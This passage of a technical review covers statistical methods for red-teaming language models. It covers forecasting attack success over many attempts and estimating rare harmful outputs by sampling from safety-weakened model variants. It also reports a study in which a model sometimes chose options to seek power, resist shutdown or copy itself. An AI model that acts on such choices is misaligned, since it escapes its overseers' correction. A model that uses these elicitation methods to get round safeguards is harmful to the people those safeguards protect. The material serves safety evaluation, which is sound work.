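An evaluator can also divide the attempts on each request among several attacks, as *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* does. However, θ then changes from one attempt to the next, so the standard fit no longer applies.

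### More requests or more attempts

As with direct tests, more attempts per request can't compensate for having too few requests. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) set out the reason for tests of AI agents. Applied to the average success rate of single attempts on K requests, their formula for the variance is

(τ² + E[θ(1 − θ)]/n)/K

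τ² is the variance of θ between requests, and E[θ(1 − θ)] is the average of θ(1 − θ) over them. A larger n shrinks only the second term, while a larger K shrinks both. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example with n = 100, differences between requests already make up 96% of the variance (own arithmetic). The formula assumes that the requests are independent draws from a wider population. Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative selection.

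For a fixed total K × n, the formula implies that the best way to measure ASR@1 is to make one attempt on each of as many requests as possible. But single attempts give no information about how θ varies across requests, so they can't support a forecast of ASR@1,000. That forecast requires at least two attempts per request, and the best number lies somewhere between two and spending the whole budget on one request.

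The SABER paper simulated different ways to divide 10,000 attempts among requests, with θ drawn from Beta(0.4, 4). The estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests, and the estimate of β with about 5 attempts on each of 2,000. For harmful requests in general, the forecast of ASR@1,000 would be uncertain by about ±3.4 points with 1,000 requests and 10 attempts each, and by ±5.1 points with 159 requests and 63 attempts each (own arithmetic). Both figures assume that the Beta distribution is exactly right. This assumption matters more with 10 attempts per request, because the forecast then extrapolates by a factor of 100.

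HarmBench has only 159 suitable requests, so the SABER paper's tests on real attacks cover a much smaller range. They predicted the success rate for the full set from part of it, with these average errors over the 12 combinations of attack, target and judge:

| Requests (K) | Attempts per request (n) | Total attempts | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 2.27 |
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 2.19 |
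| 159 | 50 | 7,950 | 2.15 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 3.46 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 2.98 |
| 159 | 5 | 795 | 3.42 |

The paper labels the two groups as totals of about 80,000 and 8,000, but K times n gives a tenth of those figures. It also does not state the target N for these errors, so they can't be compared directly with the 1.66 points for n = 100 and N = 1,000. The errors differ by at most 0.12 points within the first group and 0.48 within the second, which is no strong reason to prefer any of these splits. These results also can't be used to test the simulation's advice to use 1,000 requests.

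*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) offers some indirect evidence that forecasts are more accurate on benchmarks with far more questions. Tironi and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to four Beta distributions to five attempts per question to predict results at 60 attempts for many models. The average error was 1.4 points on 3,600 science questions and 4.8 points on 30 mathematics problems. The larger set had 120 times as many attempts in total, but they note that the models and the difficulty also differed, so the number of questions can't account for the whole gap. On another set of 30 mathematics problems, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. A small benchmark with few attempts can therefore give a forecast too vague to use, even when the method is sound.

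If a developer needs a result for harmful requests in general, adding good requests is usually more useful than going beyond 100 attempts on the existing ones. However, writing those requests and checking that they are realistic may cost more than the attempts. If only the listed requests matter, extra requests don't help, and the evaluator should use the attempts on those for which none has succeeded yet.

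### Uneven budgets that do not adapt

Logs from a live service contain different numbers of attempts for different requests. To imitate this, the SABER paper drew the number of attempts for each request at random between 1 and 2n. Errors were higher than when every request got n attempts. The random numbers did not depend on difficulty and often left hard requests with very few attempts, so this result is not evidence against adaptive sampling.

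Uneven data also affect the choice between SABER's two estimators. The anchored version starts from a measured ASR@n, but no single value can serve as that starting point when n differs between requests. The plug-in version's average error was 0.8 points lower than the anchored version's for n = 50 and N = 200, but 0.2 points higher at larger budgets.

The published predictions for this setting, all with GPT-4.1-mini as the target, miss by an average of 2.5 points (own calculation). The only two misses of five points or more were for random text variation, where the fit predicted 78.3% against an actual 83.3% under one judge and 70.5% against 76.3% under the other. The average miss is larger than the main experiment's 1.66 points, but n, N, the estimator and the set of target models all differ, so the gap does not measure how much uneven budgets worsen predictions.

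### Extrapolating or testing directly

The advantage of extrapolation depends on which method the evaluator would otherwise use. The table compares three ways to estimate ASR@1,000 on 159 requests, for the Beta(0.4, 4) example and for the robust model with α = 0.02. The figures are this report's own calculations.

| Route | Attempts, ASR@1,000 = 89.4% | Attempts, ASR@1,000 = 10.7% |
|---|---|---|
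| Fit from 100 attempts per request | 15,900 | 15,900 |
| Direct test with early stopping | 27,400 | 144,900 |
| Direct test without early stopping | 159,000 | 159,000 |

For the vulnerable model, extrapolation needs a tenth of the attempts of a full test, but early stopping needs only 1.7 times as many attempts as extrapolation. At the $8 and $40 token prices used earlier, with 500-token answers, using extrapolation instead of early stopping saves about $250. This is a small saving given that extrapolation requires an assumption about the distribution of θ.

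For the robust model, the fit uses about one-ninth as many attempts as early stopping and saves about $2,800. But after 100 attempts per request, only about 10 of the 159 requests would show any success, and those ten would largely determine α. SABER's accuracy on models this robust is still unknown.

Another fair comparison holds the number of attempts fixed. With 15,900 attempts, an evaluator could run a direct test with early stopping on a random subset of the requests. For the vulnerable model, this would cover about 92 requests and give an uncertainty of ±6.3 points for harmful requests in general, compared with ±4.8 for the fit on all 159. For the robust model, it would cover only 17 requests and give roughly ±15 points, compared with ±6.4 for the fit (own arithmetic).

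The fit's error figures assume that the Beta distribution is the right shape. If that assumption shifts the forecast by more than about 2 percentage points for the vulnerable model, or 7 for the robust one, testing the subset directly gives a smaller typical error (own arithmetic). SABER's average error was below 2 points, but its largest was 6. A 7-point shift would be very serious for the robust model, whose true rate is only 10.7%.

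The fitted curve is unnecessary once the evaluator has made N attempts on every request. Tironi and colleagues compared estimates with and without a fitted curve on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 stored attempts per question. When the sample reached the target budget, the combinatorial estimator was more accurate than the Beta mixture for all six pairings of dataset and metric. When the target budget was larger than the sample, the mixture did better than the naive estimate. With 10 attempts per question, the mixture's error in the success rate averaged over all budgets from 1 to 60 was 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 for the naive estimate. With about 40 or more attempts per question, even the naive estimate was more accurate than the mixture on this measure. These were reasoning questions, and the average includes many small budgets, so the number of attempts at which the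 naive estimate overtakes the mixture may be different for attack success at N = 1,000.

### Combining a forecast with a direct test

An evaluator can extrapolate for all requests and check the result by testing some of them directly:

1. Make 100 attempts on every request, fit the Beta distribution and record the forecast for N = 1,000.
2. List the requests with no success. The others have already broken and need no further attempts.
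3. Choose some of the unbroken requests at random, and continue each one until it breaks or reaches 1,000 attempts.
4. Add the share of requests that broke in step 1 to the unbroken share multiplied by the success rate in step 3. This gives an estimate of ASR@1,000 that does not depend on the Beta distribution.

The random choice in step 3 is essential. If the evaluator picks the requests that look most likely to break, the result will overstate the risk for the rest.

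The fit also helps decide whether step 3 is worth the money. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (2026) uses the same kind of model on coding tasks to identify when more sampling is likely to help. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, about 42 requests remain after step 1, and the fit predicts that 60% of them will break within the next 900 attempts. Continuing 20 of them takes about 10,000 attempts, bringing the total to 25,900 (own arithmetic).

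If the forecast is right, there is about a 96% chance that between 8 and 16 of those 20 requests will break. If only seven break, the direct estimate of ASR@1,000 is 82.8% instead of 89.4%, and the evaluator has good reason to doubt the fit. A sample of 20 can therefore reveal an error of six or seven percentage points, but not an error of two points. The total is close to the 27,400 attempts needed to test all 159 requests with early stopping, so for a vulnerable model the evaluator may as well run the full direct test.

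The design is more useful for a robust model. In the example with α = 0.02, about 149 requests remain after step 1, and the fit predicts that only 4.4% of them will break. Continuing to test 60 of them takes at most 54,000 attempts. If none of the 60 breaks, the 95% upper limit on the share of remaining requests that would break is 4.9%, which puts ASR@1,000 on the benchmark at no more than about 11%. The total is 69,900 attempts, less than half the number needed for a direct test with early stopping (own arithmetic).

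## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a small sample

In the robust example with α = 0.02, about 149 of the 159 requests show no success in 100 attempts, and the Beta fit bases its estimate of their risk on the other ten. An evaluator who has the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) can instead estimate θ separately for each of the 149.

Plain sampling needs too many attempts to measure rare failures. Estimating θ, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, with a standard error of about 30% takes around 11 successes, or roughly 11/θ attempts. For θ = 0.0001, that is 110,000 attempts on a single request, yet an attacker with 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (own arithmetic). Several newer methods instead sample from a model that fails more often and then calculate how often the target model would fail.

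### Importance sampling

The best-known of these methods is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives answer x to a request, and q(x) the probability that the sampling model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then θ is the sum of p(x) × h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

θ = Σ q(x) × h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

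This is the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over answers from the sampling model. The evaluator therefore draws n answers from that model and computes

(1/n) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight. If the sampling model gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the target does, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success. The estimate is unbiased as long as the sampling model can produce every harmful answer the target can.

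An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in a single run. Suppose the target model has only two harmful answers, A and B, with a combined probability of 0.0001. The table, calculated for this report from invented numbers, compares two sampling models.

| Answer | Target model | Well-matched sampling model | Weight | Poorly matched sampling model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
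| B | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |

With the well-matched model, about 250 of 500 answers are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 0.0001, with a relative standard error of 4.5%. Plain sampling would need five million attempts for the same precision.

The poorly matched model also gives about 250 harmful answers, but in 95% of runs all of them are A. The estimate is then 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In the other 5% of runs, B appears, usually once, and its large weight raises the estimate to about 0.0016, 16 times the true value. The average over many runs is correct, but hardly any run comes close to the true value. The typical run also looks precise, because its 250 equal weights again give a standard error of 4.5%.

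The ideal sampling model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target model gives them. Every weight would then equal θ, so one sample would be enough to find θ. But nobody can build this model without already knowing which answers are harmful and how likely the target model is to give them.

A good match is harder to achieve for long answers. As Yang, Mittal and colleagues explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens, so small differences compound. A 5% difference in the same direction on each of 200 tokens changes the weight by a factor of about 17,000 (own arithmetic).

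The formula also works for attacks that randomly vary their prompts. The evaluator draws a new prompt for each sample and calculates both probabilities for that prompt, so the average covers prompts as well as answers (own derivation).

### The first tests on language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simpler version of the problem by estimating how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice for the next token. The models had only one, two or four layers, and the probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could use 65,536 model calls, while the reference values came from 4.3 billion.

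Importance sampling, which here favored inputs likely to produce the token, did best. The second method, which fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and calculated the probability from its tail, was less accurate but still beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second method because importance sampling has to find actual failures. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input with a given output would be infeasible, but estimating that output's probability would be easy.

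In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have. The ranking of the other methods depended on how the scoring weighted overestimates and underestimates. One activation-based method tended to overestimate, so it did well when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily and worse when it treated both errors alike.

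### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to entire harmful answers. Their sampling model was the target model with its internal activations adjusted during use, without retraining, to make it less likely to refuse. A stronger adjustment produces more harmful answers but also makes the sampling model less like the target, so the weights become more uneven.

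Two other settings keep the sampling model similar to the target. One mixes in the target's probabilities at every token, so the sampling model can still produce any answer the target can. The other switches to the target after a certain number of tokens. The remaining tokens then have the same probabilities under both models, so they don't affect the weight.

To choose the three settings, the researchers generated k answers with random settings and looked for the combination that minimized

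−(1/k) × Σ w(x_i) × h(x_i) × log q(x_i)

Here w(x) is the answer's weight relative to the random settings, and q(x) is its probability under the combination being scored. The result is lowest for settings that favor the harmful answers the target is most likely to give. The search scores every combination on the same k answers, so it needs no further sampling. Angell and colleagues tuned the settings on 10% of the requests and used one combination for all requests. On all five target models, the tuned version had a lower error than the alternatives they compared it with.

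The tests used the same five open models and 313 requests as the 10,000-sample test described earlier, again without an attack. With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples, so the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 plain samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one such failure.

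The evidence is weakest for these rare failures, because 10,000 plain samples are too few to measure them well. One success in 10,000 is consistent with any θ between 0.0003% and 0.056%. The comparison also left out requests with no success in the 10,000 samples. Among requests with θ = 0.01%, this removes 37%, and the average reference value for the rest is 0.016%, which is 58% too high (own arithmetic). Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the reference values are unreliable at low probabilities. They also list some estimates that could not be checked against any reference value, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

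A second experiment provides firmer support. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and used importance sampling to find the riskiest version. They then took 100 plain samples for each of 100 requests, and the measured rates broadly agreed with the estimates. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of the riskiest versions, compared with 11% of the originals. The figures were 31% and 5% for Phi-4, and 64% and 17% for Qwen2.5-7B. A low θ therefore applies only to the exact wording tested.

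How much computation importance sampling saves depends on N. With 500 samples for each of 159 requests, it takes 79,500 samples in total. For the robust example, a direct test with early stopping takes about 1.38 million attempts at N = 10,000, or 17 times as many, but only 144,900 at N = 1,000 (own arithmetic). Importance sampling also requires computation for tuning, and mixing the two models means running both for every token.

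### Blending two models and extrapolating

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a method that doesn't use weights for individual answers. It blends the target model with a less safe variant, measures failure where it is common, and extends the trend to the target. They call this logit path extrapolation, after the logits, the scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities. At every token, the blended score is

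α × (target model's score) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's score)

This α has nothing to do with the Beta distribution. At α = 1 the blend is the target model, and at α = 0 it is the less safe one. The procedure for each request has three steps:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and lower it in steps of 0.05, making 10 runs at each value, until at least half of them comply with the request.
2. Raise α again, making 13 to 100 runs at each value, until none of them complies.
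3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

Suppose 30% of runs comply at α = 0.3, 3% at 0.5 and 0.3% at 0.7. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, and extending that trend gives a forecast of 0.0095% at α = 1. If the rate instead falls tenfold for every 0.15 beyond the last measurement, the true rate is 0.003%, less than a third of the forecast (own arithmetic). Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the rate was roughly linear in α while the rate was below 50%, but they warn that this may not hold in other settings.

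One test of the method used Qwen 3 4B and HarmBench requests that had produced no compliant answer in 100 runs. Some of these requests produced at least one compliant answer in 100,000 runs, and the others produced none. The method separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs.

That figure, the AUROC, measures how well the method ranks requests. It is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. If a method overstated every probability a hundredfold, its AUROC would not change, but a request with θ = 0.0001 would seem almost certain to break within 1,000 attempts, when the true chance is 9.5% (own arithmetic). The post shows individual forecasts next to measured rates but gives no average error for the estimated probabilities.

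Computation also falls by less than the number of runs. Every token requires running both models, which are the same size here, so 30 times fewer runs means about 15 times less computation (own arithmetic). The reduction is smaller still if compliant answers are longer than refusals. The number of judge calls falls by the full factor of 30.

Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but the version of importance sampling tested sampled directly from the less safe model, without the mixing, handover or tuning that Angell and colleagues used. The result therefore doesn't show that extrapolation beats their full method.

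One reader of the post pointed out that blending can miss the most common form of a failure. Suppose the target model insults users with one word in 1 of every 100,000 answers and with another word in 1 of every 1,000,000, while the less safe model uses only the second word. Blending makes only the second word more common, so the forecast misses most of the insults. Importance sampling fails in the same way when the sampling model rarely gives the target's typical harmful answers.

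### How far off the estimated probabilities are

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured the errors that the forum post had not measured. They studied insecure code instead of harmful answers, using versions of Qwen3-8B they had trained to write secure code. ALE blends a later, safer version of a model with an earlier one, then extrapolates beyond the earlier version until failures are common.

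ALE needs only one batch of 1,024 judged runs, plus some unjudged runs to decide where to measure. The token probabilities of each failed answer show how quickly that answer becomes more likely along the path. The average of these rates over all failures is an unbiased estimate of the slope of the log failure rate at that point, so the evaluator can draw the line from a single measurement. The same batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate, so the two methods can be compared fairly.

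Of 41 extrapolated failure rates, 37 were within a factor of three of a separate direct measurement, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. A threefold error can still matter. If θ = 0.0001 and N = 10,000, the true chance of at least one success is 63%, but the forecast could be anywhere from 28% to 95% (own arithmetic).

The next table shows eight of the 12 results for longer pieces of code. The first column gives the share of the target's failures that also appeared in the sampled batch. The last two columns give each estimate divided by the directly measured rate, so 1 is a perfect estimate.

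| Target's failures also in the batch | Measured failure rate | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 0.11% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 94% | 0.009% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 97% | 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 100% | 0.72% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation when the batch contained nearly all the target's types of failure. When the batch contained few or none of them, importance sampling's estimates were up to 77 times too low or 11 times too high, while extrapolation usually stayed close. Evaluators can't use this to choose a method, because finding the overlap requires the direct measurement they want to avoid. They can compare the two estimates, but both are far too low in the third row.

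These tests cover one base model, fixed prompts and a few coding tasks. Harmful answers to open-ended requests can take many more forms than a few lines of code, so I expect poor overlap to be more common there.

### Rarer failures and methods that need no second model

Angell and colleagues' method of tuning the sampling model needs some harmful answers to learn from, but Yang and colleagues point out that these may be too rare to find. They instead train a copy of the model toward the failure, using a signal that gives guidance even before any failure has occurred, and they limit how uneven the weights become.

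For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training compute included. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The 800-fold gain was for estimating how often particular tokens appear in the output, and the larger of the two models tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters, so it is not evidence of a similar gain for harmful answers from a large model.

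Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use no second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They start many answers with the target model, pause them at intervals, and group them by how likely each seems to become harmful. They then copy answers in small groups and drop some in large ones, keeping each group's total weight unchanged.

Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished answers look like refusals and two do not. The method might continue 50 answers from each group, with a weight of 0.0196 for each refusal and 0.0004 for each of the others. If one of the others turns out to be harmful, it adds 0.0004 to the estimate instead of the 0.01 it would add with equal weights (own arithmetic). The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it noisy. Liu and colleagues group answers by the model's internal activations and report that this is more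 efficient than plain sampling on several safety tasks. An evaluator who later changes the definition of harm can reuse the same answers without introducing bias.

### Who can use these methods

Most of these methods require access to the model's weights, or at least its full token probabilities. Developers have this access to their own models, and often have versions with less safety training as well. Outside evaluators have it for open-weight models. Evaluators who can only prompt a closed model and read its answers cannot calculate the probability it would give to an answer that another model wrote.

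| Method | Access to the target model | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | Examples of harmful and harmless requests |
| Logit path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Scores for every possible token | A less safe model with the same vocabulary |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Probabilities for every possible token | An earlier or later version with the same vocabulary |
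| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activations, and the ability to continue unfinished answers | A way to group unfinished answers |

Two other approaches work without access to the model's weights, but neither has been shown to work for harmful requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly cuts an answer at a random point, generates a new ending, and tends to keep the version that scores higher on the property of interest. The method needs only the model's answers, but the evaluator must be able to make the model continue a partial answer. It also needs a score that rises gradually as answers approach the failure, which a yes-or-no verdict on harm does not provide. The paper's experiments measured how hard a tiny story-writing model's output was to read, so they provide little evidence about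 safety. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

The other approach applies importance sampling to the prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues generated mathematics questions from templates and concentrated on those most likely to cause errors. Because they controlled how often each question appeared, they could calculate the importance weights without seeing inside the model. Across three models, including the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this took up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. In principle, an evaluator could do the same with an attack that varies prompts at random, since the evaluator's software sets the probability of each variation.

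Even with full access, current reasoning models are harder to test this way. Angell and colleagues did not test reasoning models or multi-turn conversations. Their formula extends to both, but the weight then has to cover the model's reasoning and all its turns. With 2,000 reasoning tokens before a 500-token answer, each weight is a product of 2,500 ratios instead of 500, which makes a good match between the two models much harder to achieve.

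## Forecasting failures across deployment traffic

The methods so far estimate the risk of requests that the evaluator already has. After release, users send a model huge numbers of requests that nobody tested, most of them only once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to predict the resulting failures from a much smaller test set. Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, works even if every answer in the test was harmless, because θ still varies between requests. If the riskiest of 100 requests has a θ of 0.1% and the riskiest of 1,000 has a θ of 1%, the riskiest of 100,000 probably has an even higher θ.

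Let K be the number of test requests, as before, and D the number of deployment requests. The method assumes that both sets are drawn at random from the same source. A reworded request counts as a separate request here because it has its own θ.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-request risk** is the highest θ among the D requests.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of requests whose θ exceeds a threshold τ, such as 50%. It counts only requests that bring out the failure routinely.
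- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when users send each of the D requests once:

1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) … (1 − θ_D)

Aggregate risk can be high even when each request is unlikely to cause a failure. If each of 100,000 requests has a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, at least one failure is almost certain.

For randomly drawn requests, the expected aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − average θ)^D (own derivation). The formula badly overestimated ASR@N, where the attacker retries the same requests, but it is correct when every attempt uses a new one. The average is hard to measure, however. Suppose one request in 10,000 always produces a failure and the others never do. About ten of 100,000 deployment requests would fail, but a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no failing requests (own arithmetic). A forecast therefore has to account for requests riskier than any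 in the test.

### A straight line through the highest scores

The evaluator first estimates θ for each test request and converts it to a score, using natural logarithms:

s = −log(−log θ)

A θ of 0.1% gives a score of −1.93, 10% gives −0.83, and 50% gives 0.37. Because the score has no upper limit, extrapolating a trend in it can never produce a probability above 100%.

Let S(s) be the share of requests with a score above s. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which

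S(s) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(s − μ)/σ))

where μ sets the location and σ the spread. For high scores, the inner exponential is a small number ε, and 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε. Taking logarithms then leaves a straight line:

log S(s) ≈ −(s − μ)/σ = a × s + b

with a = −1/σ and b = μ/σ. The scores as a whole need not follow a Gumbel distribution. The line only requires that their maximum does.

The theory does not determine which of the three types applies to a language model. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a model's average log-loss falls predictably with more computation. Drawing more requests and keeping the riskiest is also a form of optimization, so the log of that request's failure probability might also rise predictably. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but the evidence for using it comes from the experiments.

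The fit uses only the ten highest test scores and an estimate of how rare each one is. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from a published plot that the estimated share for the i-th highest score was i/(K + 1). Ordinary regression of the logarithms of these shares on the scores gives a and b.

The forecast for the riskiest of D requests is the score that one request in D exceeds. Setting log(1/D) equal to a × s + b and solving for s gives

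s_D = −(log D + b)/a

and converting back gives θ_D = exp(−exp(−s_D)). Jones and colleagues print the last step with −b instead of +b, which is a sign error that anyone implementing the method from the paper should correct.

### An example with invented scores

Suppose the ten highest scores among 1,000 test requests are −1.50, −1.62, −1.70, −1.74, −1.80, −1.83, −1.85, −1.88, −1.90 and −1.92. The corresponding values of θ run from 1.1% down to 0.1%. If a tester sent each of these ten requests once, there would be a 97% chance of seeing no failure at all. The regression gives a = −5.44 and b = −15.04, which leads to these forecasts (own arithmetic):

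| Deployment requests (D) | Forecast score | Forecast θ of the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.50 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% |
| 100,000 | −0.65 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.23 | 29% |

The same line gives the behavior frequency: about one request in 37,000 would have a θ above 10%, and one in 25 million would have a θ above 50%. For aggregate risk, the 100 riskiest of 100,000 requests would together produce about 2.8 failures on average if users sent each once. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 94% or higher, although the forecast for the riskiest request is only 15%.

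The forecast of 15% is uncertain for two reasons. Even if the line were exactly right, the highest θ among 100,000 random requests would vary between deployments, with a 95% range of 9% to 38%. The line also depends heavily on its top point. If the highest test score were −1.40 instead of −1.50 (a θ of 1.7% instead of 1.1%), the forecast would rise to 22%. At −1.60, the forecast would fall to 11% (own arithmetic).

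### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 different prompts for each question. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They divided the prompts into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the highest θ in the deployment set.

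The paper also tests a simpler forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores. This is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log θ. The simpler forecast extrapolates from ordinary requests instead of the riskiest ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
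| Worst-request risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, dangerous substances | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-request risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For worst-request risk on the dangerous substances, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The straight-line forecast came within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000 (own arithmetic). Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average error in probability was less than two percentage points.

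Larger test sets reduced the error. With 1,000 requests it was between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on the size of the deployment, while with 100 it was usually around 2. The log-normal forecast hardly improved with more data.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The straight line underestimated worst-request risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. An unbiased method would do so about half the time, so the straight line tends to overestimate the risk.

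The rows on misaligned choices come from a test without an attacker. Claude wrote about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives an assistant) for jobs such as sales or medical advice. The target, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then answered two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. θ is the probability that the target chose that option, which the researchers could measure exactly.

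The errors in worst-request risk look much smaller than those for dangerous substances, but many of these probabilities were already high, which leaves less room for error. In the cases that needed a forecast, where no test prompt had pushed θ above 50%, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. The two methods were about equally accurate for averages and similar summaries over ten questions. Answers to short multiple-choice questions may also be weak evidence of what a model does in longer tasks.

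### Choosing between a cheap and a costly attacker

The forecast can also help a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, decide how to spend its budget. In one experiment, the team wanted the single prompt with the highest θ. It could generate prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku or with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 sample prompts from each model to forecast which model's best prompt would have the higher θ on the same budget.

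The forecast chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. Its accuracy was low partly because the choice made little difference in some settings. When the two results differed by more than two orders of magnitude, it was right 79% of the time. In one case, it correctly favored ten times as many prompts from Haiku over fewer from Sonnet, although Sonnet's best prompt was improving faster with each additional prompt.

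### From a fixed sentence to actual harm

Most of these tests measured harm indirectly. For each dangerous substance, Jones and colleagues wrote one sentence containing the harmful information and computed the probability that the model would answer with exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model per request, without generating any text, which made it feasible to check forecasts against 90,000 requests. But a model that gave the same information in other words would count as safe.

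The measure of behavior frequency was the probability of one key word, given the words before it in the sentence. This probability is higher than that of the whole sentence, but it applies to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer, which many services don't allow.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested something closer to real harm. The researchers sampled 100 answers per prompt for 10,000 prompts, or 500 per prompt where harmful answers were very rare, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word. Forecasts of worst-request risk for 1,000 to 10,000 requests had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test set. The forecast gave warning in 75% of cases where θ stayed below 50% in the test but exceeded it in deployment.

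The error of 0.17 can't be compared with the 1.7 for the fixed sentence. With 100 answers per prompt, the smallest measurable nonzero rate is 1%, so two nonzero rates can't differ by more than two orders of magnitude.

Sampling also introduces a bias, because the fit uses the highest observed rates, some of which are high by chance. Suppose all 1,000 test requests have a θ of 1%. After 100 answers to each, the highest observed rate would be at least 5% in 97% of tests (own arithmetic), and the fit would extend a tail that does not exist. In the experiment, both the forecasts and the rates used to check them came from such samples, so the comparison could hide part of this bias.

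Measuring θ this way for 1,000 requests takes 100,000 answers. At 500 tokens per answer and the $8 and $40 token prices used earlier, that would cost about $2,200. Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning requests that are unlikely to end up among the top ten, or using importance sampling to estimate small values of θ.

### Rewordings and unseen requests

Angell and colleagues followed the second suggestion and replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates of θ for the 25 rewordings of each StrongREJECT request. Grok-3, which wrote the rewordings, refused four of the 313 requests, leaving 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests.

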